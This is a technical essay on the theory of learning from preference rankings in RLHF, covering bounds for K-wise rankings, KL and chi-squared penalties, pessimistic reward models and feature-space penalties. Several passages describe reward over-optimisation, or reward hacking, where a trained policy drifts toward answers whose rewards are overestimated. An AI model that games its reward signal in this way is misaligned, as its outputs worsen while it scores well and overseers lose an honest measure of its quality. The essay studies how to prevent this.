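If a ranking of nine answers gives as much information as a dozen comparisons, a good bound should shrink as K grows. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, object that no earlier bound does this. They list Zhu and colleagues' bound with a factor of K², which comes from Theorem 4.1. Theorem 4.2 avoids that factor but doesn't improve with K either.

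Lee and colleagues study the online setting, where the learner chooses which answers labellers see. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt and selects up to K of the N available answers, and a labeller ranks them according to the PL model. After the last round, the learner returns the greedy policy. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, selects answers whose reward differences are still uncertain. In its pair-splitting version, it scores a set of answers by adding up the squared feature differences of all its pairs, weighted by the inverse of the information collected so far and by the slope of the logistic curve, then dividing the sum by the number of answers. The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring pair and keeps adding the answer that raises the score most, until the set has K answers or no addition raises the score.

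If S_t is the set shown in round t, the policy's suboptimality is at most of order

(d/T) · √(Σ_t 1/|S_t|)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks faster with T. When every set has K answers, this is d/√(KT), so going from pairs to rankings of eight halves the bound.

The proof uses the fact that M-AUPO selects a set whose score is, up to a constant, at least that of the pair formed by the best answer and the answer the final policy would give. The information gained from a set of |S_t| answers is about |S_t| times the set's score, and the total information that can be gained about d features grows only logarithmically with T. Larger sets therefore reduce the uncertainty in fewer rounds.

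Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/(K√T), a factor of √K below the upper bound. The latter is probably closer to the true rate. A ranking consists of K − 1 successive choices that each give a limited amount of information, so their total shouldn't grow faster than K. Neither bound accounts for the labeller's time. If ranking eight answers takes four times as long as comparing two, the extra time cancels the gain that the upper bound guarantees.

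The main term has no factor exponential in the reward range because Lee and colleagues set aside the rounds in which some pair is very uncertain. In all other rounds, the reward gap that matters is at most 1, where the logistic curve is still steep. The exponential factor appears instead in the faster-shrinking term, which is d²e^(6B)/T for the pair-splitting version. Ignoring constants, the main term is larger only once T exceeds d²K · e^(12B), or about 20 million rounds for d = 5, K = 5 and B = 1.

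Lee and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with d = 5 and B = 1 but only 200 rounds, so its results serve more as separate evidence than as illustrations of the theorem. Suboptimality fell as K rose from 2 to 10. At K = 5 it ended at 0.04 with the full-ranking loss and 0.02 with pair-splitting. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how the full-ranking version selects answers, which requires approximate averages over possible rankings. That can't be the whole explanation, because pair-splitting also had slightly lower suboptimality, 0.07 against 0.08, when the answers were selected at random. The fitting method may also contribute, because Lee and colleagues update the parameter in small steps instead of computing the exact MLE, and pair-splitting takes more steps per ranking. The result doesn't contradict Theorem 4.3, which concerns exact estimates and large samples.

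They also tested the pair-splitting version on two sets of real questions and answers, TREC-DL and Nectar, using features from the language model Gemma-2B. Suboptimality again fell as K rose from 2 to 7. A separate reward model ranked the answers in place of human labellers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people rank seven answers as reliably as they compare two.

### Full rankings against pairs in practice

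Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) made the cleanest recent comparison in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, where they trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that handles images and text, ranked K camera images by how close the task was to completion. The researchers fitted a reward to such rankings with either the PL loss or the pair-splitting loss, using the same number of rankings for each. They also tried plain pairwise comparisons with the same number of queries. The table gives mean percentage success rates over five runs, with the PL loss before the slash and pair-splitting after it.

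| Task | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 | 89 |
| Close a door | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 | 39 |
| Press a button | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 | 38 |

Pair-splitting had the higher mean in six of the nine cases. The largest difference, 26% against 7%, favoured the PL loss and had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple tests. No other difference came close to significance. These results are roughly as expected, since an advantage of 4 to 9% in variance is far too small to see in five runs whose standard errors reach 22 percentage points. More surprisingly, longer rankings had no clear advantage over pairs. The model may have ranked similar images poorly, or something other than the reward may have limited the robot.

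For language models, *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2026) trains the model directly on ranked choices, without a separate reward model. It reports beating competitive baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. These gains support using rankings. But the method uses other choice models as well as richer data, including a Mallows model, which makes a ranking less likely the further it is from a central ranking. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of using a full-ranking likelihood instead of splitting rankings into pairs.

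In November 2023, Zhu, Jiao and three colleagues released a reward model based on Llama2-7B-Chat. Zhu, Frick and colleagues state in *Starling RM 7B alpha* that they trained it with the K-wise estimator, MLE_K, on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. A larger model, *Starling RM 34B*, used the same estimator and data. The chatbot they trained with the smaller reward model scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills. According to its model card, *Starling LM 7B alpha*, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher.

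That result provides little evidence about the estimator. The model cards include no comparison with a reward model trained on the same rankings split into pairs, and at K = 7 theory predicts only a modest difference. GPT-4 also graded the benchmark, so the chatbot had been trained on its grader's preferences. The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* quotes the developers' conclusion that the training mainly improved the style of the answers.

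### Whole trajectories and long-run value

So far, actions have not affected later states. Zhu and colleagues extend the theory to problems with H steps, where labellers compare two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that start in the same state. The BTL model now applies to the total reward of each trajectory, and xᵢ becomes the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. The proof of Lemma 3.1 then applies almost unchanged.

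The constant gets much worse, however. Total rewards can differ by up to 2HLB, so HLB replaces LB in γ, and the number of comparisons required grows roughly like exp(4HLB). With LB = 0.5, going from one step to six raises 1/γ² from 26 to 164,000. The γ printed in Lemma 5.1 leaves out exp(2HLB), the term that causes this growth, but the proof includes it. The growth is exponential because the bound allows the largest possible reward gap at every step. If the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the trajectory is, the exponential dependence on H disappears.

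Theorem 5.2 gives a pessimistic policy the same kind of guarantee as before, provided the learner knows the transition probabilities. Without them, the learner can't work out which states a policy will visit, so it can't compute the average features that the penalty depends on. A language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time meets this condition, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The condition fails in a conversation, where the next state depends on what the user writes back.

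Labellers can also compare single actions by their long-run value, as when a chess player judges two moves by where they lead. Zhu and colleagues model this with the optimal Q-function, Q⋆(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If Q⋆ is linear in the features, the error bound is the same as in Lemma 3.1, and any exponential dependence on H comes only from the range of Q⋆. The greedy policy performs well when the data cover every direction in feature space.

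Zhu and colleagues leave open how to handle poor coverage when comparisons are based on Q⋆. Pessimism requires a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy, including policies that make mistakes after the first move. Comparisons based on Q⋆ assume perfect play after that move, so they provide no information about how much later mistakes would lower a policy's value.

### Rewards from observed behaviour

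Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behavior, without comparisons. In the maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the expert chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This choice is the first step of a PL ranking whose candidates are all the trajectories that start from the same state. The maximum-likelihood analysis therefore applies too, and Zhu and colleagues describe the result as the first sample-complexity bound for the method.

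With deterministic transitions, and with |T| for the largest number of trajectories from any starting state, Lemma 6.1 gives

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C · √[|T|²(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²]

With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million possible trajectories, so the factor |T|² is about 10¹². The exponent in the constant γ should be −4HLB instead of −4LB, because the proof bounds a trajectory's total reward as if it were the reward of a single step.

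The factor |T|², like the K⁴ for rankings, is probably an artefact. When all trajectories have the same reward, the information in one observed choice is exactly half of Σ_D, however many trajectories there are. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice into pairs that compare the chosen trajectory with each of the others could improve the bound. Computing the estimate is easier than the bound suggests, because Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm obtains the gradient from expected visits to each state, without listing the trajectories.

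## Whether a penalty for leaving the reference policy can replace pessimism

Pessimistic MLE relies on a confidence set that is impractical to compute for a large neural network. Developers usually instead penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the model that RLHF training starts from. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for such a penalty, which InstructGPT's developers used to keep the policy close to the original model and within the coverage of its data. Later theory supports this claim when the penalty is strong and labellers compared answers from the reference policy. With a weak penalty, the policy can fail in much the same way as the greedy policy.

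This failure is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 that as training pushes the estimated reward up, the true reward first rises and then falls. Zhu and colleagues cite this as the practical counterpart of their theorem on the greedy policy. The match is loose, because the theorem concerns the final policy and not how the policy changes during training. But the explanation fits, because early in training the policy still gives answers like those that labellers compared, and later it shifts to answers whose rewards are overestimated.

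Developers can compute the confidence set if they train only the last layer of the reward model, because the data covariance then has a few thousand rows. If they train the whole network, every parameter counts as a dimension, and a model with a billion parameters needs a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. The reward is also no longer linear in the parameters, so the worst case has no simple formula, and the algorithm would have to search the set for the worst parameters for every candidate policy. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in this case, and point to heuristics from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning.

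### What the penalty does

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over answers drawn from the trained policy π, where π₀ is the reference policy. Training maximises

J_η(π) = E[r(s, a)] − (1/η) · E[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s))]

A larger η means a weaker penalty. To find the best policy, define

π_r(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(η r(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt the objective then equals (log Z(s) − KL(π ‖ π_r))/η. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π_r, so π_r is optimal.

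If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(η r) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does its average Z(s). Therefore

exp(−η) ≤ π_r(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ≤ exp(η)

An overestimated answer can become at most exp(η) times as likely as it was before training. An unpenalised greedy policy has no such limit.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this limit to analyse the plug-in policy, which is π_r with the estimated reward in place of the true one. ("Greedy" in the title means only that the policy makes no allowance for uncertainty. The policy is still random.) Its offline theorem for the BTL model guarantees a loss of at most ε in J_η, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

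n ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate rewards and C measures coverage. The true reward must be among the candidates. The required number grows like 1/ε, whereas the bound for pessimistic MLE requires a number of order 1/ε².

The faster rate comes from the smoothness of the penalised problem. When two answers are nearly tied, a small error in the reward can flip a greedy policy from one to the other, and the loss is proportional to the error. The plug-in policy only shifts some probability between them, and near the maximum of J_η a small shift lowers J_η by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. The proof bounds the loss by η times the mean squared error of the reward under a policy that lies between the plug-in policy and the optimal one. This policy makes any answer at most exp(η) times as likely as π₀ does, so switching to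 pairs of answers from π₀ multiplies the bound by exp(2η). Switching from those pairs to the ones in the dataset multiplies it by C. On the dataset, the squared error of the MLE falls like 1/n.

The exponential factor limits what the theorem can say about weak penalties.

| η | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | 6η · exp(2η + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 121 |
| 3 | 20 times | 20,000 |
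| 5 | 148 times | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 79 billion |

The simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* are online, with new comparisons arriving as the policy improves, so they don't test this offline result. They use six actions, five-dimensional features and η = 1. Plug-in sampling had only slightly higher cumulative regret than methods that add a bonus for uncertain answers.

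### Why the two theorems do not conflict

Theorem 3.9, from 2023, shows that a policy that uses the estimate without pessimism can fail however large n is, while the newer theorem shows that such a policy learns quickly. But the two theorems measure loss differently. Theorem 3.9 compares the greedy policy with the best possible answer. The newer theorem compares the plug-in policy with the best policy under the penalty, which by design keeps some probability on worse answers.

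Reducing η makes the second target easier to reach but moves it further from the first. Suppose the best answer has probability p under the reference policy. Always giving that answer incurs a penalty of log(1/p)/η, so the optimal penalised policy earns at least the best reward minus log(1/p)/η. This bound guarantees a gap of at most ε only if η is at least log(1/p)/ε, which makes the factor exp(2η) at least (1/p)^(2/ε). With p = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, the factor is about a trillion. The 1/ε rate therefore doesn't carry over to the first target.

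The theorems also differ in the data they require. The coefficient C is the largest value, over prompts and pairs of answers, of

π₀(a|s) π₀(a′|s) / [μ₁(a|s) μ₂(a′|s)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second answers in the dataset. If the reference policy generated both answers independently, C is 1. But in the four-action example, labellers never see a₄, so C is infinite for any reference policy that can choose a₄, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Excluding a₄ doesn't help much. If the order within each pair is random, a₃ fills each slot with frequency 1/(2n), and C grows like n², faster than the number of comparisons.

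The plug-in policy can fail here too, even with the penalty. Suppose the four actions are equally likely under the reference policy and η = 1. After the unlucky comparison, the plug-in policy gets an average true reward of −0.74, compared with −0.45 for the reference policy, and further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ don't change this. The penalty does help, since the greedy policy would get −0.9 or −1.

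C also doesn't depend on which answers appeared together, because it multiplies their separate frequencies. Suppose half the comparisons are between a₁ and a₂ and half between a₃ and a₄, with the two answers in random order. With a uniform reference policy, C is 1 even though no comparison links the two pairs. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently. A dataset with deliberately matched pairs would need a different condition.

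Theorem 3.2 assumes less about coverage than the plug-in theorem does. It requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to compete with, while the plug-in theorem requires coverage of everything the reference policy might produce. Sampling from the reference policy automatically meets the plug-in theorem's requirement, so that theorem suits the common practice of collecting comparisons on a model's own outputs.

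### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Even with such data, the exponential limit on probability ratios can still allow over-optimisation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, which averages π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) over answers from π, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. With both penalties and rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most 1 + ηR, up to a constant, compared with exp(ηR) under KL alone. At ηR = 10, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

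The chi-squared penalty is closer to pessimism because it measures how far errors in the reward can grow. Write Δ for the error in an estimated reward gap and C^π for the average ratio under π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π|Δ| ≤ √(C^π · E_π₀[Δ²])

The second factor under the root is the squared error on answers like those in the data, which comparisons can reduce. The first factor measures how much of that error carries over to the new policy. It serves the same purpose as the coverage term in Theorem 3.2, but without a confidence set.

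Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO treats log(π/π₀)/η as the reward. Their version, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the probability ratio, and clips extreme values. For any comparison policy π and a suitable penalty strength, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

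J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V · exp(2R) · √(C^π · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where J is the plain expected reward, c is a constant, V limits the reward gaps that candidate policies can imply, and |Π| is the number of candidates. As in Theorem 3.2, only the comparison policy needs good coverage. The best penalty strength depends on C^π, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. A choice that ignores C^π still works, but C^π then replaces its square root in the bound.

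They illustrate the problem with one prompt and four answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer, with reward 1/2, half the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), and a fourth answer has the remaining probability. One rare answer has reward 1, while the other and the fourth have reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which rare answer is the good one. With n comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one.

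If η = 2 log n, the KL-penalised policy multiplies the wrong answer's weight by n² and the safe answer's by n. Each then has about half the probability, and the policy does about 1/4 worse than the safe answer. A weaker penalty widens this gap. With a penalty weight of order 1/√n, χPO puts only about 1/√n of the probability on the wrong answer.

This example alone doesn't show that every KL penalty fails. With η = log n, the wrong answer's weight grows by a factor of only n, and the loss is about 1/√n, the same order as for χPO. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction in their appendix to argue that no strength works. In general, an answer with probability 1/n stays rare only if η grows no faster than about log n, but a penalty that strong may itself reduce the reward by an amount of order 1/log n.

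Nor does the example contradict the plug-in theorem. At η = 2 log n the factor exp(2η) is n⁴, so the theorem would require far more than n comparisons. (Huang and colleagues also credit the 2023 paper with showing that PPO and DPO need coverage of all policies. Its negative theorem concerns the unpenalised greedy policy.)

### Building pessimism into the reward

Another approach is to lower the reward estimates themselves, so that ordinary policy training can use them without further correction. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a fitted reward model with a method called PET. At each step they sample 64 answers to a prompt and pick the one the current model scores highest. They then adjust the model to reduce that answer's advantage over answers from the reference policy, while keeping the model's predictions of the labellers' choices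 accurate. This lowers the reward of overestimated answers unless the comparisons support their high scores.

This is close to the worst-case search in Algorithm 1, but it penalizes poor fit instead of setting a hard boundary. The reference policy is the baseline, as the reference vector v is in Algorithm 1.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of posts to summarise, using the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b for both the policy and the reward model. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with a human-written one. The table shows how often Qwen preferred the trained policy's summary, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

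| Reward used by PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Before any reinforcement learning, the supervised model won 25.6% of the time. Maximising the ordinary reward without a penalty therefore made the summaries much worse, as one would expect from the 2023 analysis. Either pessimism or a KL penalty prevented this, and the best results with each differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Using both did worse than using one. On this task, pessimism can replace the KL penalty, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer it.

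The bracketed figures also show how far the plug-in theorem is from practice. A KL divergence is an average log ratio, so it can't exceed the largest log ratio, which is at most η when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A divergence of 9.2 would therefore require η to be at least 9.2, and at that value the theorem's factor is about 15 billion. PPO only approximates the optimal policy, but the penalty clearly helped in a range where the theorem can't explain the benefit.

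Pessimism had a clearer advantage on IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review positively. Xu and colleagues used about a quarter of the usual data for this task. PPO on the pessimistic reward scored 98.3, against 95.0 for DPO, 92.8 for χPO and 91.8 for PPO with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty. The model that scored the reviews had also generated the preference labels, so the score measures the true reward directly. On summarisation, χPO's win rate was 39.2% and DPO's was 38.8%, so the theoretical difference between their penalties had little visible effect.

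Their theorem applies to policies that pick the best of n samples, and guarantees that the result is nearly as good as any such policy the data cover. It doesn't apply to unpenalised PPO, which produced the main results. Best-of-n sampling improved at every value of n they tried, for example from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples.

### When the top answer is all that matters

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (April 2026), Kang returns to the measure that the 2023 paper used, the loss from always taking the answer with the highest estimated reward. Kang proves that with n comparisons of answers from the reference policy, the expected loss is at most a constant times exp(−cn). In the online version, where each round's answers come from the current KL-penalised policy, the total loss over all rounds stays below a fixed limit.

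The proof shows that any candidate reward with the wrong top answers must fit the data worse, on average, by at least some amount γ. As comparisons accumulate, the chance that such a reward still fits best falls exponentially, so the losses summed over all rounds are finite. This sum counts only what the top-ranked answers would have lost and excludes losses from the random answers that labellers still see, some of which are worse.

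Kang assumes that the true reward belongs to a compact class of candidates and that fitting finds the exact optimum. The most demanding assumption is that, under every candidate reward, the best answer to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least a uniform margin Δ > 0. Kang defends this by arguing that users can't reliably distinguish nearly tied answers.

Besides ruling out near-ties in the true reward, the margin restricts the set of candidate rewards. Changing a reward by less than Δ/2 everywhere can't change its top answer. If one can move continuously from any candidate to any other, as in the linear class that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao use, all the candidates must therefore agree on the best answers, and there is nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes that fall into separate pieces, such as a finite list of rewards. It therefore doesn't apply to the four-action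 problem, which also lacks the required data.

Coverage also matters here, through the constant c, which is proportional to γ². If two candidates differ only in the reward of an answer with reference probability p, only comparisons that include that answer can distinguish them. Then γ is at most of order p, and the number of comparisons the theorem requires grows like 1/p², where p may be tiny for a long text.

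Kang's simulations use six actions that the reference policy chooses equally often, so coverage is good from the start. In the online runs, the loss fell almost to zero well before round 100. Offline, with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the average loss better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.875 against 0.656). The true reward had a margin of 0.27, but the fitted class included a reward that ties all six actions, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The simulations succeeded anyway, so the method may work under weaker assumptions than the proof requires.

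### Pessimism for groups and for learned features

Other researchers have used the 2023 confidence bound where labellers disagree systematically. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, study an existing method, MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward for each group of labellers and trains the policy to serve the worst-off group. They apply Lemma 3.1 to each group, with the group's own number of comparisons in place of n. A group that supplies 5% of the data has a confidence set about 4.5 times as wide as one based on the full dataset, ignoring λ. (They also copy the printed γ, with LB where 2LB belongs.)

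Mukherjee and colleagues replicated a film-review experiment in which the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly until that group made up about 20% of the population. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons and let each group weight those traits differently. Their confidence sets shrink as the whole dataset grows, and they report win-rate gains of up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

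*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is less directly linked to the 2023 paper. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of learned features, keeping what helps to predict preferences and discarding the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in these features. Miao and colleagues penalise such answers by their Mahalanobis distance from the supervised model's answers, which weights distance by the inverse of the features' covariance.

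Zhu, Jordan and Jiao object that a KL penalty restricts the policy too much, while Huang and colleagues object that it is too weak. Both can be right, because a KL penalty discourages harmless changes of wording that barely affect the reward estimate, yet it can let a rare answer whose reward is overestimated become thousands of times more likely.

Miao and colleagues state that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of learned features. Their penalty is similar in form to the one in Algorithm 1. If the compared answers to a prompt are independent samples from the supervised model, the covariance of their feature differences is twice the covariance of the features. If v is also set to the average features, the two distances agree up to a constant factor. However, Algorithm 1 applies its penalty to the policy's average features, so deviations on different prompts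 can cancel, whereas Miao and colleagues penalise each answer separately.
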